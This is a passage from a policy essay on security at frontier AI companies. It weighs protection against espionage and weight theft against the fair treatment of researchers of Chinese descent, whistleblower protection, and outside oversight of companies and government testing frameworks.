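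Aschenbrenner accepted that security would slow research, perhaps by 10 per cent, and that no company wants to slow down while its competitors do not. But he argued that the country would be better off making 90 per cent of the progress and keeping it secret than making all of it and losing it to China. He also argued that tightening security gradually would hurt less than a sudden crackdown later.

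The point about competition is sound and supports rules that apply to every company. But Aschenbrenner's arithmetic rests on his assumption that without tight security, thieves would get everything at once and could use it immediately. Stolen algorithms, like the bomb's design, would be less useful to a country that lacked the means to apply them. His assumption fits copied weights better.

Harris and Harris recommend funding software that makes strict security less annoying to work with. This software would cost little compared with the computing, and it would also give researchers fewer reasons to look for ways around the rules.

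### Suspicion of whole groups

Harris and Harris report that Chinese intelligence singles out people of Chinese descent, including some American citizens, and threatens their relatives in China. Even if this is right, a company could easily respond by wrongly distrusting everyone with a Chinese name. Most of those people would be innocent, and some would leave. The United States made a similar mistake when it deported Qian Xuesen.

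In November 2026, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) discussed the evidence needed before acting on newspaper reports that a suspected Chinese intelligence operative had targeted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Its paper *Espionage, AI, and the Risks of Strategic Overreaction* argued that the allegations did not prove that anyone had passed on technology or that Huang had acted improperly. Nvidia's board had started an independent investigation and said it had no reason to think that secrets had leaked, and China denied the story. CSET accepted that doing too little could expose important technology, but warned that overreaction could damage the industry that the policies were meant to protect.

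The same standard applies to ordinary researchers, who have no board to speak for them. A fairer check would ask everyone the same questions about relatives, property and debts that a foreign government could use against them, and offer help as well as scrutiny. Someone who can report a threat to his mother without losing his job is more likely to report it. Such a check would not have caught Fuchs, Greenglass or Koval, because nobody was threatening them. To find spies who act from conviction, investigators have to look at each person's own history, which varies among people born in the same country.

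Harris and Harris also want an executive order that would let companies dismiss people over background check results without facing a lawsuit. This would remove a real obstacle, but a researcher whom the check wrongly flagged could not sue, so the government would need to provide another way to appeal.

### Secrecy and outside oversight

Groves hid the bomb from almost all of Congress, and an AI company or government can also use security to avoid questions. By September 2026 the White House had finished a voluntary framework for testing the strongest models but had not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported in August that officials and companies were working on secret safety measures and that lawmakers had attacked the administration's approach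 as "ad-hoc". The White House also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back models from British government testers until it could ensure American systems were secure, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). There may be good reasons for that request, but it would leave fewer outsiders checking the models.

OpenAI's firing of Aschenbrenner in 2024 shows how hard it can be to tell whether a company is enforcing security or protecting itself. According to Harris and Harris, the alleged reason was that he had leaked sensitive information, but he had also written an internal memo criticising what he considered the company's poor security.

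Outsiders can't easily check such an allegation. A company that wants to keep algorithmic secrets must be able to punish people who mishandle them, but it can use the same power to remove critics and call it security. Harris and Harris quote a former researcher who said that AI companies were cracking down on technical staff they suspected of talking to the government. A rule against unauthorized disclosure would not have stopped Fuchs, who had already decided to break it. Such a rule mostly restrains people who intend to obey it, including those who want to report a danger.

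Arnold, who has written books on excessive government secrecy, replies that openness can't protect a company from a foreign intelligence service. His plan matches the level of secrecy to the risk. Companies with moderately risky models would have to be open about their safety tests but keep weights and new algorithms secret. RAND's scale for algorithmic secrets also includes whistleblower protection, starting at its second level, so RAND evidently considers it compatible with secrecy.

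Outside evaluators also need to see some of a company's secrets, and a spy could steal those secrets from the evaluators' computers. A company could sign a written agreement with an evaluator listing the subjects its researchers may discuss, like the agreement that governed exchanges between Chicago and Los Alamos. The evaluator would need to help write the list, because a company that wrote it alone could leave out whatever it did not want tested.
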